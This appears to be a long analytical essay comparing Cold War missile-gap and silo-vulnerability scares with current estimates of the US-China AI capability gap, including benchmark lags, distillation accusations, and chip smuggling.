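A large attack might also suffer from errors shared among warheads. Random misses average out over 2,000 warheads, but a mistake in the map of the Earth's gravity, or an unexpected wind over a missile field, would shift many of them in the same direction. A shift of less than about 100 metres would hardly matter, but one of about 280 metres (0.15 nautical miles) would cut the 72 percent to 50 percent. Planners could not measure this error in advance because neither country had fired a missile over the North Pole, the route a real attack would have taken.

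Planners were also unsure how strong the silos were. No government had ever exposed one to a nuclear explosion, and the atmospheric tests that ended in the early 1960s had produced few measurements at pressures above 200 psi. Bunn and Tsipis considered a case in which silos were 20 percent harder than expected, yields were 25 percent lower, and accuracy and reliability were each 10 percent worse. In that case, with light fratricide (some warheads disabled by the explosions of others), the attack would destroy 45 percent of the silos. They concluded that no one could predict the losses more precisely than between 50 and 90 percent.

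They had accepted the American estimate of Soviet accuracy, as most sceptics did at the time. If the CEP was really 385 metres, the same run of bad luck lowers the result to about 28 percent, even before counting any fratricide.

In the unfavourable case, aiming a third warhead at every silo would have raised American losses only from 45 to 57 percent. The Soviets would have used 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 American ones, depleting their own arsenal faster than the American one.

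The Americans might also have launched their ICBMs during the half hour before the first warheads landed. Washington had renounced that policy because a false alarm would be catastrophic, but no Soviet planner could rely on the promise. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985), a survey of more than 40 published calculations of nuclear exchanges, treats whether the side under attack waits for the warheads to land before launching as one of the factors on which everything else depends. Leitenberg thought it very likely that most published estimates greatly exaggerated American losses because they ignored such uncertainties. He had the same doubts about estimates of an American attack on Soviet silos.

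These obstacles would have been a strong reason not to attack unless Soviet leaders were convinced that an American attack was about to begin, in which case destroying even half the silos might have seemed better than waiting. Whether they would have attacked therefore depended partly on what they thought their missiles were for.

### What Soviet leaders wanted the missiles for

Podvig looked for the answer in what the Soviets built. They put much work into missiles that could still be launched after a nuclear attack. Guidance systems from the 1970s allowed a missile to launch two and a half to three minutes after an explosion near its silo. From 1977 to 1979 the Soviets ran nuclear tests to learn how radiation affected missiles and their electronics, and the results led them to redesign the guidance systems at great cost. They also worked on mobile missiles, warning radars and more reliable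 ways of sending launch orders.

The Soviets gave less attention to accuracy. Between 1978 and 1980 they tested a warhead that steered itself to the target by radar and would have been much more dangerous to silos. They stopped work on it in 1980, returned to the idea in 1984, and never deployed it. Podvig thinks a government set on destroying silos would probably not have stopped such a project. His argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because a country planning to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive retaliation, and technical trouble can stop a project that leaders want.

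The American agencies had inferred Soviet aims partly from the steady growth of the force. They forecast about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988 if the Soviets ignored arms control limits. But the Soviets had planned for 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and no growth after that. They chose three MIRVed missiles instead of one largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and to save money on converting silos.

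Former Soviet officials gave a similar account in interviews that the contractor BDM published for the Pentagon in 1995. John Hines, who directed the study, also used the interviews in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). He wrote that the defence industry had more influence than the armed forces over how many weapons the country built. One officer remembered 12 ICBM programmes running at once. According to the National Security Archive, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded by its account of the industry's influence.

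The interviews partly support the alarmed side. The Soviets did seek nuclear superiority. Soviet commanders preferred to strike first if war came, and General Andriian Danilevich, who advised the general staff on doctrine, said that a pre-emptive strike would have targeted ICBM silos, airfields and command centres. Hines also found that Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, had favoured large numbers and a first strike over survivability and accuracy. That is somewhat at odds with Podvig's account, in which the Soviets chose a retaliatory force in the early 1970s, but in both accounts accuracy was a lower priority.

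The interviews contradict Team B on whether Soviet leaders expected to win. Hines found "profound pessimism" among the military about whether a first strike could succeed, and the officers who understood the subject did not think any meaningful victory was possible. They wanted superiority because they thought it would make their country safer. Danilevich said the political leaders never discussed starting a nuclear war. He described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button for a simulated retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale and asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

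Retired officers have reasons to make their side look peaceful, and memories fade. Kataev was also interviewed, so the interviews are not wholly independent of the archive. But the officers volunteered unflattering things, including the preference for striking first and the weakness of their own forces. One, Aleksei Kalashnikov, had calculated that after a full American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles. The research institute of the Soviet rocket forces put the figure at 10 percent.

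That weakness gave Soviet commanders a reason to fire before American missiles landed. They distinguished between starting a war and pre-empting an enemy who was already preparing to launch, and the National Security Archive reports that pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. It adds that American officials had come to play down the possibility of Soviet pre-emption, even while they exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. In a crisis, those officials might have taken steps that looked to Moscow like preparations for an attack.

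The American agencies' own view had come closer to this by the time of the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986). They still thought that the Soviets were trying to shift the balance in their favour and were preparing to fight a nuclear war if one came. But they judged that Soviet leaders would not have high confidence in their forces and would probably avoid a direct clash in peacetime. If those leaders had convincing evidence that a large American or NATO strike was coming, the agencies expected them to try to strike first. Soviet leaders could fear such an attack, and strike first because of it, even if their missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos.

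## What the scares caused: weapons, budgets and Soviet reactions

Many of the American missiles that Soviet commanders feared in the 1970s dated from the years of the first scare. By 1967, ten years after Sputnik, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 Polaris submarines. The missile gap does not fully explain this buildup. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and then ordered missiles, but Eisenhower had already planned about half of the force.

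### What Kennedy inherited and what he added

According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, part of the State Department's official record, Eisenhower's last goals were 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, for a planned total of 844.

McNamara reviewed these plans in his first month. On 20 February 1961 he proposed adding $2.0 billion to a defence budget of $41.8 billion, with just over half of the increase for nuclear forces and air defence. In the memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that deterrence did not depend on comparing missile numbers before an attack, "except in a most indirect way". He worried more that retaliation rested almost entirely on bombers at about 60 bases, two-thirds of them unprotected in normal times. An enemy could also cut off all high-level command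 by destroying about a dozen other sites. This was Wohlstetter's argument. It did not require a Soviet lead, but it did require the Soviets to have more than the four ICBMs they actually had, which McNamara could not yet know.

In his March *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) asked for 29 Polaris submarines, to be delivered at twelve a year instead of five. He also wanted about half the bombers on 15-minute alert and enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production if needed. He called the spare capacity insurance and admitted that the country might never use it. In the same request, he dropped two squadrons of the large Titan missile, reduced the B-70 bomber to a research project and phased out the Snark missile, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *March 28, 1961*.

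Kennedy told Congress that deterrence involved more than a simple comparison of missiles. Yet in the next sentence he said it was publicly acknowledged that the United States "has not led the world in missile strength". McNamara had told reporters the month before that he could find no evidence of a missile gap.

The historian Christopher Preble argues that the Kennedy administration kept the myth of the missile gap alive to justify a massive build-up, and notes that two supplementary requests raised the defence budget by more than 15 percent. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the missile gap increased spending. McNamara's February additions came to about 5 percent, and 40 percent of that was for limited wars. Kennedy asked for more that summer during a crisis over Berlin, when he was also enlarging the Army.

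Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (UC Press, 1980) gives the missile gap a smaller role. It also stresses the programmes Kennedy inherited and the bargaining among the services, Congress and the White House. The two accounts overlap, but the dates of the decisions help distinguish them.

| Stage | Minuteman | Polaris missiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's goals, January 1961 | 540 | 304 | 844 |
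| Added before the corrected estimate of September 1961 | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Added after it | 400 | 192 | 592 |
| Final force | 1,000 | 656 | 1,656 |

The division is rough, because Eisenhower's Minuteman goal ran only to mid-1964 and he might have wanted more for later years. But Kennedy's largest addition came after his intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 launchers.

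### Why the totals did not fall

McNamara had begun work on the larger force before that correction, and he sent the services a draft on 29 August. *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (LeMay 1961) objected on behalf of the Air Force that the draft fell too far short of what the services wanted. The Office of the Historian's *September 1961* dates the new estimate to 21 September, and the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* reached the White House a few days later. It still credited the Soviets with 25 to 50 launchers, so McNamara was probably not yet using the new estimate, but even his figures did not put the United States behind.

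McNamara recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 on railway cars by mid-1967, along with 656 missiles on submarines. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on rails, and the Navy wanted 720 on submarines. McNamara then worked out what each force could do in 1967 after absorbing a well-planned Soviet attack. On middling assumptions, his force and the services' would each destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities, though the services' would cost about $10 billion more over five years. The services' force did better against military targets, but it would still destroy only 25 percent of hardened ICBM sites, compared with 7 percent for McNamara's.

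This was a strong argument against 2,600 Minuteman missiles, and it could equally have been made against 1,000, as several of Kennedy's advisers noticed. In the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, they told him that most of them thought the totals exceeded any purely military need, especially given the latest intelligence. They asked why the United States needed 41 submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already on order would threaten about 150. The Budget Bureau and Carl Kaysen of the White House staff pressed for cuts in the missile programme but lost.

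McNamara argued in his defence that the Soviets might still build a large force. His list of targets for 1967 allowed for 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet ICBM sites, though he admitted there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any. The possibility of a future Soviet lead still shaped the plans, even though the idea that the Soviets were already ahead had collapsed. The worry was reasonable, since Podvig's figures show that the Soviets had 1,254 ICBMs by 1970.

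But McNamara had already bought a cheaper hedge. He was expanding factory capacity to more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month and expected to have new ones in silos about 26 months after deciding to build them. He was also confident of detecting a larger Soviet programme in time to respond. If he was right about all this, he could have waited to order more missiles.

Politics probably explains the difference. According to the November memorandum, even McNamara's totals might need "a major effort" to explain to a public that had come to expect ever more missiles. Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many. At the event recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk being behind in four years' time.

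Preble is right that Kennedy did much to create that expectation. But the officials who set the totals in late 1961 no longer believed in the gap, and Ball's account of bargaining better explains why the figure was 1,000 rather than 600 or 2,600. McNamara later refused an Air Force request for 1,200. One of his reasons, according to the National Security Archive (2019), was that MIRVs would let the same number of missiles hit more targets. MIRVs, which made silos vulnerable in the 1970s, had therefore appealed to him partly as a way to limit the number of missiles.

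### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) links the timing to Berlin, where American officials thought Khrushchev would take greater risks if he believed his boasts about missiles still worked. The Soviet defence minister replied that Washington was "preparing a surprise nuclear attack".

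Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, but the Americans did not find out until 1961. Their ignorance had protected him, because they believed his threats and did not know where to aim. His missiles stood in unprotected sites and took a long time to prepare for launch, so a rival who had located them might hope to destroy them.

Naftali bases his account on records of the Soviet leadership that became available about 2003. He says Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans would now use military strength to frighten others into concessions, as he had been doing. Khrushchev increased the pressure around the world instead of keeping quiet until his own missile programme caught up. Naftali also found it odd that nobody in Washington suggested telling Khrushchev privately that his bluff had failed, since the Kennedy brothers had a private channel to him.

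Kahan and Long think Khrushchev's main reason for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962 was to repair the nuclear balance quickly and cheaply. Matching the Americans in ICBMs would have taken a huge programme, but the Soviets already had plenty of medium-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba. The deployment roughly doubled the number of warheads that Soviet ballistic missiles could deliver against the United States.

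There are several rival explanations. Khrushchev said he was protecting Cuba from an American invasion, which he had grounds to expect after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He may also have wanted to respond to the American missiles in Turkey, strengthen his position on Berlin, or recover his standing in the Kremlin.

The defence of Cuba explains why Khrushchev chose the island better than it explains why he sent missiles, because Soviet troops might have deterred an invasion with less risk. Berlin and Kremlin politics are hard to separate from the nuclear balance, since the failure of the bluff had weakened him in both. The American missiles in Turkey were also connected to the first scare, because basing missiles in Europe had been Washington's public response to Sputnik.

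None of this proves that the missile gap caused the Cuban crisis. Kahan and Long wrote without access to Soviet records, and Naftali offers the connection as his belief. Khrushchev would have been behind in ICBMs even without the American scare. But the scare helped to widen the American lead, and because it had been so public, Washington had a strong reason to refute it publicly. Khrushchev was partly responsible, since his boasts encouraged the Americans to build.

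### What the build-up made safer

The Naval History and Heritage Command credits the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis to American nuclear forces that were "relatively immune to preemptive strike". Kahan and Long agree that the missiles in Cuba could not seriously endanger the American ability to retaliate. However, Kennedy's additions provided very little of this security in October 1962. McNamara's schedule called for 96 Polaris missiles and no Minuteman missiles in service by mid-1962, and the Polaris submarines came from Eisenhower's programme. The first Minuteman missiles went into their silos in Montana during the crisis, in some haste. The Air Force secretary assured Kennedy that safety precautions would delay any launch by hours, but crews could have launched the missiles at once.

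The case for the build-up is stronger when judged over the following years. In early 1961, a president who received warning of an attack had to get his bombers off the ground within minutes or lose most of them. McNamara thought that wars are caused by decisions rather than incidents, and he wanted forces that would not depend on quick decisions in confusing circumstances. Missiles in hardened silos and submarines gave a president time to check whether a warning was real. That should have made an accidental war less likely, however many missiles the Soviets had.

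Most of this benefit came from where the missiles were based. Twenty-nine submarines could hide as well as 41, and McNamara wrote that a three-to-one lead in ICBMs would be inadequate if the missiles were unprotected and close together. The number of missiles mattered more for the Minuteman's other purpose, striking Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. McNamara refused to seek a full first-strike capability, partly because the Soviets would find it intolerable and might start an arms race. But a Soviet planner could not easily tell whether a force able to hit his missiles was meant for retaliation or for a first strike. McNamara added to Soviet fears of an attack when he said in June 1962 that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at military targets and spare cities.

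In November 1961, Kennedy's advisers asked whether the programme would provoke a Soviet build-up. They thought the question too difficult to answer with confidence, and it still is. At the JFK Library event, Fred Kaplan said the American missiles may have spurred the Soviets to match them, but that others think the Soviets would have built theirs anyway. Podvig's evidence of how far industrial inertia drove Soviet programmes in the 1970s gives some support to the view that they would have. If the American missiles did spur the Soviets, the American response to the missile gap helped create the Soviet force that later raised fears of a window of vulnerability.

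### The weapons of the second scare

Podvig names three American programmes that the window of vulnerability helped to bring about: the MX, the Trident II submarine missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles. The Air Force had already been planning a successor to the Minuteman since the early 1970s, and the Navy had been working on the Trident submarine for about as long. The scare gave both services a better argument for missiles that could destroy Soviet silos. The Strategic Defense Initiative followed the scare, in March 1983, but Reagan's aim of protecting the whole country went far beyond protecting American missile silos.

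The plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters came directly from the fear that American missile silos were vulnerable. The Soviets would have needed at least 5,000 warheads to be sure of destroying the missiles and their 2,000 warheads. That was most of the 6,200 to 6,500 warheads they planned to have on their ICBMs. The shelters would have worked less well if the Soviets had built the 10,000 that American intelligence expected, because they could have hit every shelter and still had half their warheads left.

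Von Hippel recounts that after Nevada and Utah refused the shelters, the government began putting 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos in 1986. This made the original problem worse, because those silos became more tempting targets. Two Soviet warheads could destroy ten American warheads in an MX silo, compared with three in a Minuteman III silo. The Scowcroft Commission had reasons for accepting this, even though the programme owed much of its support to the fear that silos were vulnerable.

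The Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990 with eight warheads, was a more coherent answer to the window of vulnerability. It was accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, and the submarines carrying it were very hard to find. But the window was supposed to have closed by then, and according to Podvig's figures it had never existed.

### Launching before the warheads land

Another response to vulnerable silos was to plan to fire the missiles after sensors detected an attack but before the first warhead arrived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called this both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack". Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials discussed the policy in the late 1950s, although von Hippel describes it as an interim measure that followed the failure of the shelter plan. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command considered it politically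 unacceptable but militarily the best answer to a different threat, an attack by submarine missiles meant to stop the Minuteman force from launching. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, remembers practising it a hundred times.

The official standing of launching on warning changed during the second scare. In 1970 Nitze had said that it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he thought the United States might be forced into it if the silos became vulnerable. By 1979 the Carter administration had added a launch-under-attack option to the secret war plan. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, thought Soviet leaders would be less likely to attack if they feared their missiles would hit empty silos.

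William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued in October 1979 for cancelling the option of launching missiles under attack. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough", that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later. His superiors did not take the advice. In November, the North American air defence command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. Reagan's later directive said the United States would not rely on launching under attack but should leave the Soviets unsure whether it would.

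The option to launch under attack is probably the scare's most dangerous legacy, because it reversed the main benefit of the 1960s build-up. Silos and submarines had given presidents time to wait before responding, and launch under attack took away much of that time for the ICBMs. Von Hippel notes that the United States still keeps the option for its silo-based missiles.

### Why the Soviets put missiles on the road

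Von Hippel also argues that the MX and Trident II, by threatening Soviet and Chinese silos, led both countries to move a large share of their ICBMs to mobile launchers. The dates contradict this claim for the Soviet Union.

| Missile | Soviet development began | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Temp-2S, road-mobile | 1969 | Soviets gave it up in arms talks |
| Topol, road-mobile | 1977 | 1985 |
| RT-23, rail-mobile | 1979 | Improved version, 1987 |

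The Soviets started developing the Topol nine years before the first MX entered service, and had deployed 99 of them a year before it did. Podvig traces their first attempts at a mobile ICBM to the 1960s and attributes the programme to the limits of silo hardening. If an American weapon prompted those attempts, it was more likely the thousand Minuteman missiles than the MX.

A weaker version of von Hippel's claim may still hold. Soviet planners could see American missiles becoming more accurate well before the MX arrived, and the number of Topols rose from 99 in 1986 to 288 in 1990. The increase may have been a response to the new American missiles, or it may have been planned already. Including 33 missiles on trains, almost a quarter of Soviet ICBMs were mobile by 1990. Mobile missiles were harder for the Americans to destroy, so Soviet commanders had less reason to fire first in a crisis.

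## How well is the AI gap measured, and how much of it is being taken?

Several writers have compared the fear of Chinese AI to the missile gap. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl did so in 2022 in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They warned of "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to build a weapon because it wrongly thinks a rival is doing the same. Their other example was the atomic bomb. American scientists hurried to build it before Germany could, although Hitler had decided in June 1942 not to sprint for one. Belfield and Ruhl accepted that the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew, and called for better intelligence rather than less vigilance.

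They thought this mistake especially likely with AI because software may be harder for outsiders to verify than ordinary weapons. They cited Missy Cummings, an AI expert who had argued that a country could fake AI progress fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily trying to copy abilities nobody had. Garrison Lovely drew the parallel in 2024 in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, complaining that unsupported claims about China were driving policy. In *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) applies the parallel to a newer argument, that China will win if American companies slow down. He thinks this argument misreads what Beijing can do.

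In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl could point to American dominance in chips, research and talent. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one so good that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). In October 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only one American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher, with 58.

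Khrushchev bluffed about a missile force that hardly existed, but Moonshot was not bluffing about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone with enough chips can now download and test. The comparison therefore fails for today's Chinese models. It may still hold for the fear that China is about to take the lead, depending on how large the AI gap is and whether it is closing.

### The current estimates

People who publish estimates mostly agree that the United States is ahead, but they disagree about how far. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives one of the shortest gaps. He writes books and a newsletter about language models and has no obvious stake in the answer. For an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index designed for comparisons over time.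 The lag is the number of days between the two models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes a similar approach with its own indexes in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and named the American models it matched. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and one of DeepSeek's in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two governments also jointly assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the result in an interview with Froman, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

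The American developers have also estimated the gap. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, and Sasha Baker, who has the same job at OpenAI, gave their estimates in the summer of 2026 on a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, transcribed as *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

| Source | Date | Chinese or open model | Ability | Gap in months |
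|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Leading open models | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading open models | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| US and UK governments | Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking | About 6 |
| Anthropic (Chhabra) | Summer 2026 | Best Chinese models | Not specified | 6–9 |
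| OpenAI (Baker) | Summer 2026 | Best Chinese models | Not specified | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

The months for CAISI run from the release of the matching American models to the release of GLM-5.2 in June.

Chhabra and Baker have the clearest interests. Their companies compete with Moonshot, which charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also campaigns for controls on chip exports, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Chhabra among the officials behind the original controls of 2022. It isn't obvious which way these interests would bias an estimate of the gap, since claiming a large lead helps a company sell its models, but claiming that the lead is in danger helps it ask for protection. CAISI's position is also awkward,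 because it is part of a government that was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from when people start and stop counting. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, 64 when it released the weights on 4 November, and 93 when Raschka wrote on 3 December. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until the next release, even though neither model changes, so a measurement taken just before a Chinese launch will look much worse for China than one taken just after.

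The measured gap also depends on which skill is tested, though not in a consistent direction. Epoch AI found open models further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer in hacking. The two used different tests and mostly different models, so neither result shows that Chinese developers are particularly weak or strong at hacking.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, and the score then overstates how well the model will do on new work. The same can happen with closed American models, so the difference suggests that it happens more with open models, or that open models do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

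In the summer of 2026, two Chinese models were said at launch to match American ones, but other assessments put them months behind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. About two weeks later, CAISI judged its general ability equal to that of an American model from the previous December. Moonshot then presented Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, and its benchmark results looked similar to those of Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* answered "Not quite". Raschka estimates K3's lag at 95 days, and the American and British governments estimate it at about six months in hacking.

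Almost all these tests also leave out unreleased models. Froman notes that the leading American companies are holding back their most advanced models. Chhabra didn't say whether he had Anthropic's unreleased models in mind, but if he did, that would help explain why his figure is two or three times Raschka's. Chinese developers may also hold models back, or release versions weaker than the ones they have. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec warns in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* that the public numbers may not give the full picture. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. A hacking test of the public version will therefore understate what the company can build.

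Most of the measurements compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. This makes little difference for now, because the best open models are Chinese. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. But these comparisons would leave out a Chinese company that kept its best model closed.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the gap as shrinking from 12–14 months to two or three, and AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7. But in the longest series of measurements, the gap has both narrowed and widened. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, takes its figures from a chart of Epoch AI's general index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025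 and 9 in November 2025. A straight line through the first two readings would have put China ahead by about March 2025. The missile estimators made much the same mistake when they assumed a steady Soviet build-up.

Some observers now expect the gap to widen further. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation.

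A gap in months can also hide what a particular model can do. *Red Lines*, a report on seven Chinese developers, argues that Americans should judge Chinese systems by their capabilities and not only by how far behind they are. It finds that these systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. Epoch AI's own work supports this. In October 2026 its researchers used GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind in hacking, to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

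### Four ways American work reaches Chinese developers

Part of China's position in AI comes from American work, which reaches China by routes that differ in how much they transfer and how well outsiders can document them.

Stealing a model's weights would transfer the most capability, but there is the least evidence for it. By McGuire's account, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips and distillation to make Kimi K3, but not of stealing weights. There is no public case of a Chinese developer running the stolen weights of a leading American model. That is some evidence against theft by companies, because the owner could compare a published copy with the original, and a company that had stolen the newest model would have little reason to release one that was months behind. Neither reason applies to an intelligence service that used a stolen model in secret. *Can the US Afford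 to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state.

There is much more evidence for distillation, most of it from the companies that say they are its victims. In reports published in February and June 2026, Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of extracting at least 44.8 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP lists more than 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The exchanges attributed to Alibaba took place over about six weeks. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation on their own services, but nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts.

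Many of the queries pass through "transfer stations", relay services that hide where a customer is. SCSP points out that using one does not prove distillation, because people in China also use them just to access American models. McGuire adds that Kimi K3 often gives its name as Claude and writes in a style similar to Claude's. This is decent evidence that Claude's answers were in its training data, but weaker evidence of a deliberate campaign, since the internet contains a lot of text generated with Claude.

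Even critics of distillation accept that it has limits. A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text and then refines it, and a rival model's answers help mainly with the refining. McGuire says they replace only part of the training process. Chhabra said, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen", where the kitchen is the chips.

Some of the chips are American as well. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Colin Kahl, who hosted the podcast with Chhabra and Baker, mentioned reports of smuggled Nvidia chips and of Chinese developers working remotely through data centres in Malaysia. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips. Smuggling has evidently not ended the shortage. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three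 days after presenting Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Unlike a copied model, a smuggled chip contains none of the American developers' work on AI, but it lets Chinese engineers do more of their own work.

Published research and hired staff are the hardest to count, and much of this transfer is legal. Chinese engineers can read American papers, and researchers who have worked in American laboratories can go home. But the movement of people seems to favour the United States. Belfield and Ruhl reported that more than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and did. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, writes that Chinese researchers still come for higher pay, better colleagues and much greater computing power.

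Sceptics think that talk of theft understates the skill of the Chinese companies. GLM-5.3 matched leading American models despite its small size, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The team behind the model released its first language model in March 2021 and a much larger one in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A shortage of computing power may also have helped, by giving Chinese companies a strong reason to use it efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A report for the Center for a New American Security, described by CNAS (2026), treats distillation as another response to the same shortage. These explanations are compatible, and a skilled team will learn more from a rival model's answers than a weaker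 one.

### Would the lead be 18 months without distillation?

Chhabra said that without distillation the American lead would probably be closer to 18 months. His figures imply that distillation saves Chinese developers 9 to 12 months. He did not explain how Anthropic had arrived at its estimate. SCSP, which is otherwise sympathetic to the accusation, warns that analysts cannot use benchmark scores alone to separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation.

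If the American lead would have been 18 months without distillation, as claimed, then the best Chinese model at Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 would have been about as good as the best American model of January 2025. That American model scored about 142 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's model of the same month scored about 139, and Kimi K3 scored 158. So Chinese developers would have gained about 3 points by their own efforts in those 18 months, and distillation would account for the other 16.

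This is hard to believe, unless DeepSeek's score in January 2025 also depended heavily on distillation. The calculation is rough, with two of its three scores read off a chart. It also assumes that Chhabra was comparing released models. If he was counting back from models Anthropic had not yet released, the American model to compare would be later and better, and the share left for distillation would be smaller. Still, the 18-month figure needs more support than he gave it. Baker, whose company has much the same interest, said only that distillation gives Chinese developers "a leg up" and that they would have very capable models anyway.

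Differences among the Chinese companies don't fit a simple version of the claim either. Anthropic counted more than eight times as many exchanges for Alibaba as for Moonshot, and Z.ai does not appear in its counts. Yet Moonshot and Z.ai made the leading open models of 2026. This is weak evidence, because the counts cover different periods and only Anthropic's models. A few well-chosen questions may also be more useful than millions of routine ones.

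An experiment would be better. An American developer could refine two copies of an unrefined open-weight model with the same computing power, using a stronger rival's answers for only one of them. Epoch AI equates a gap of 8 points with about four months, so every two points between the results would represent roughly a month. The result would depend on how well the team could refine models without help, which is the very skill in dispute for the Chinese companies, but it would at least show whether an effect of 9 to 12 months is plausible.

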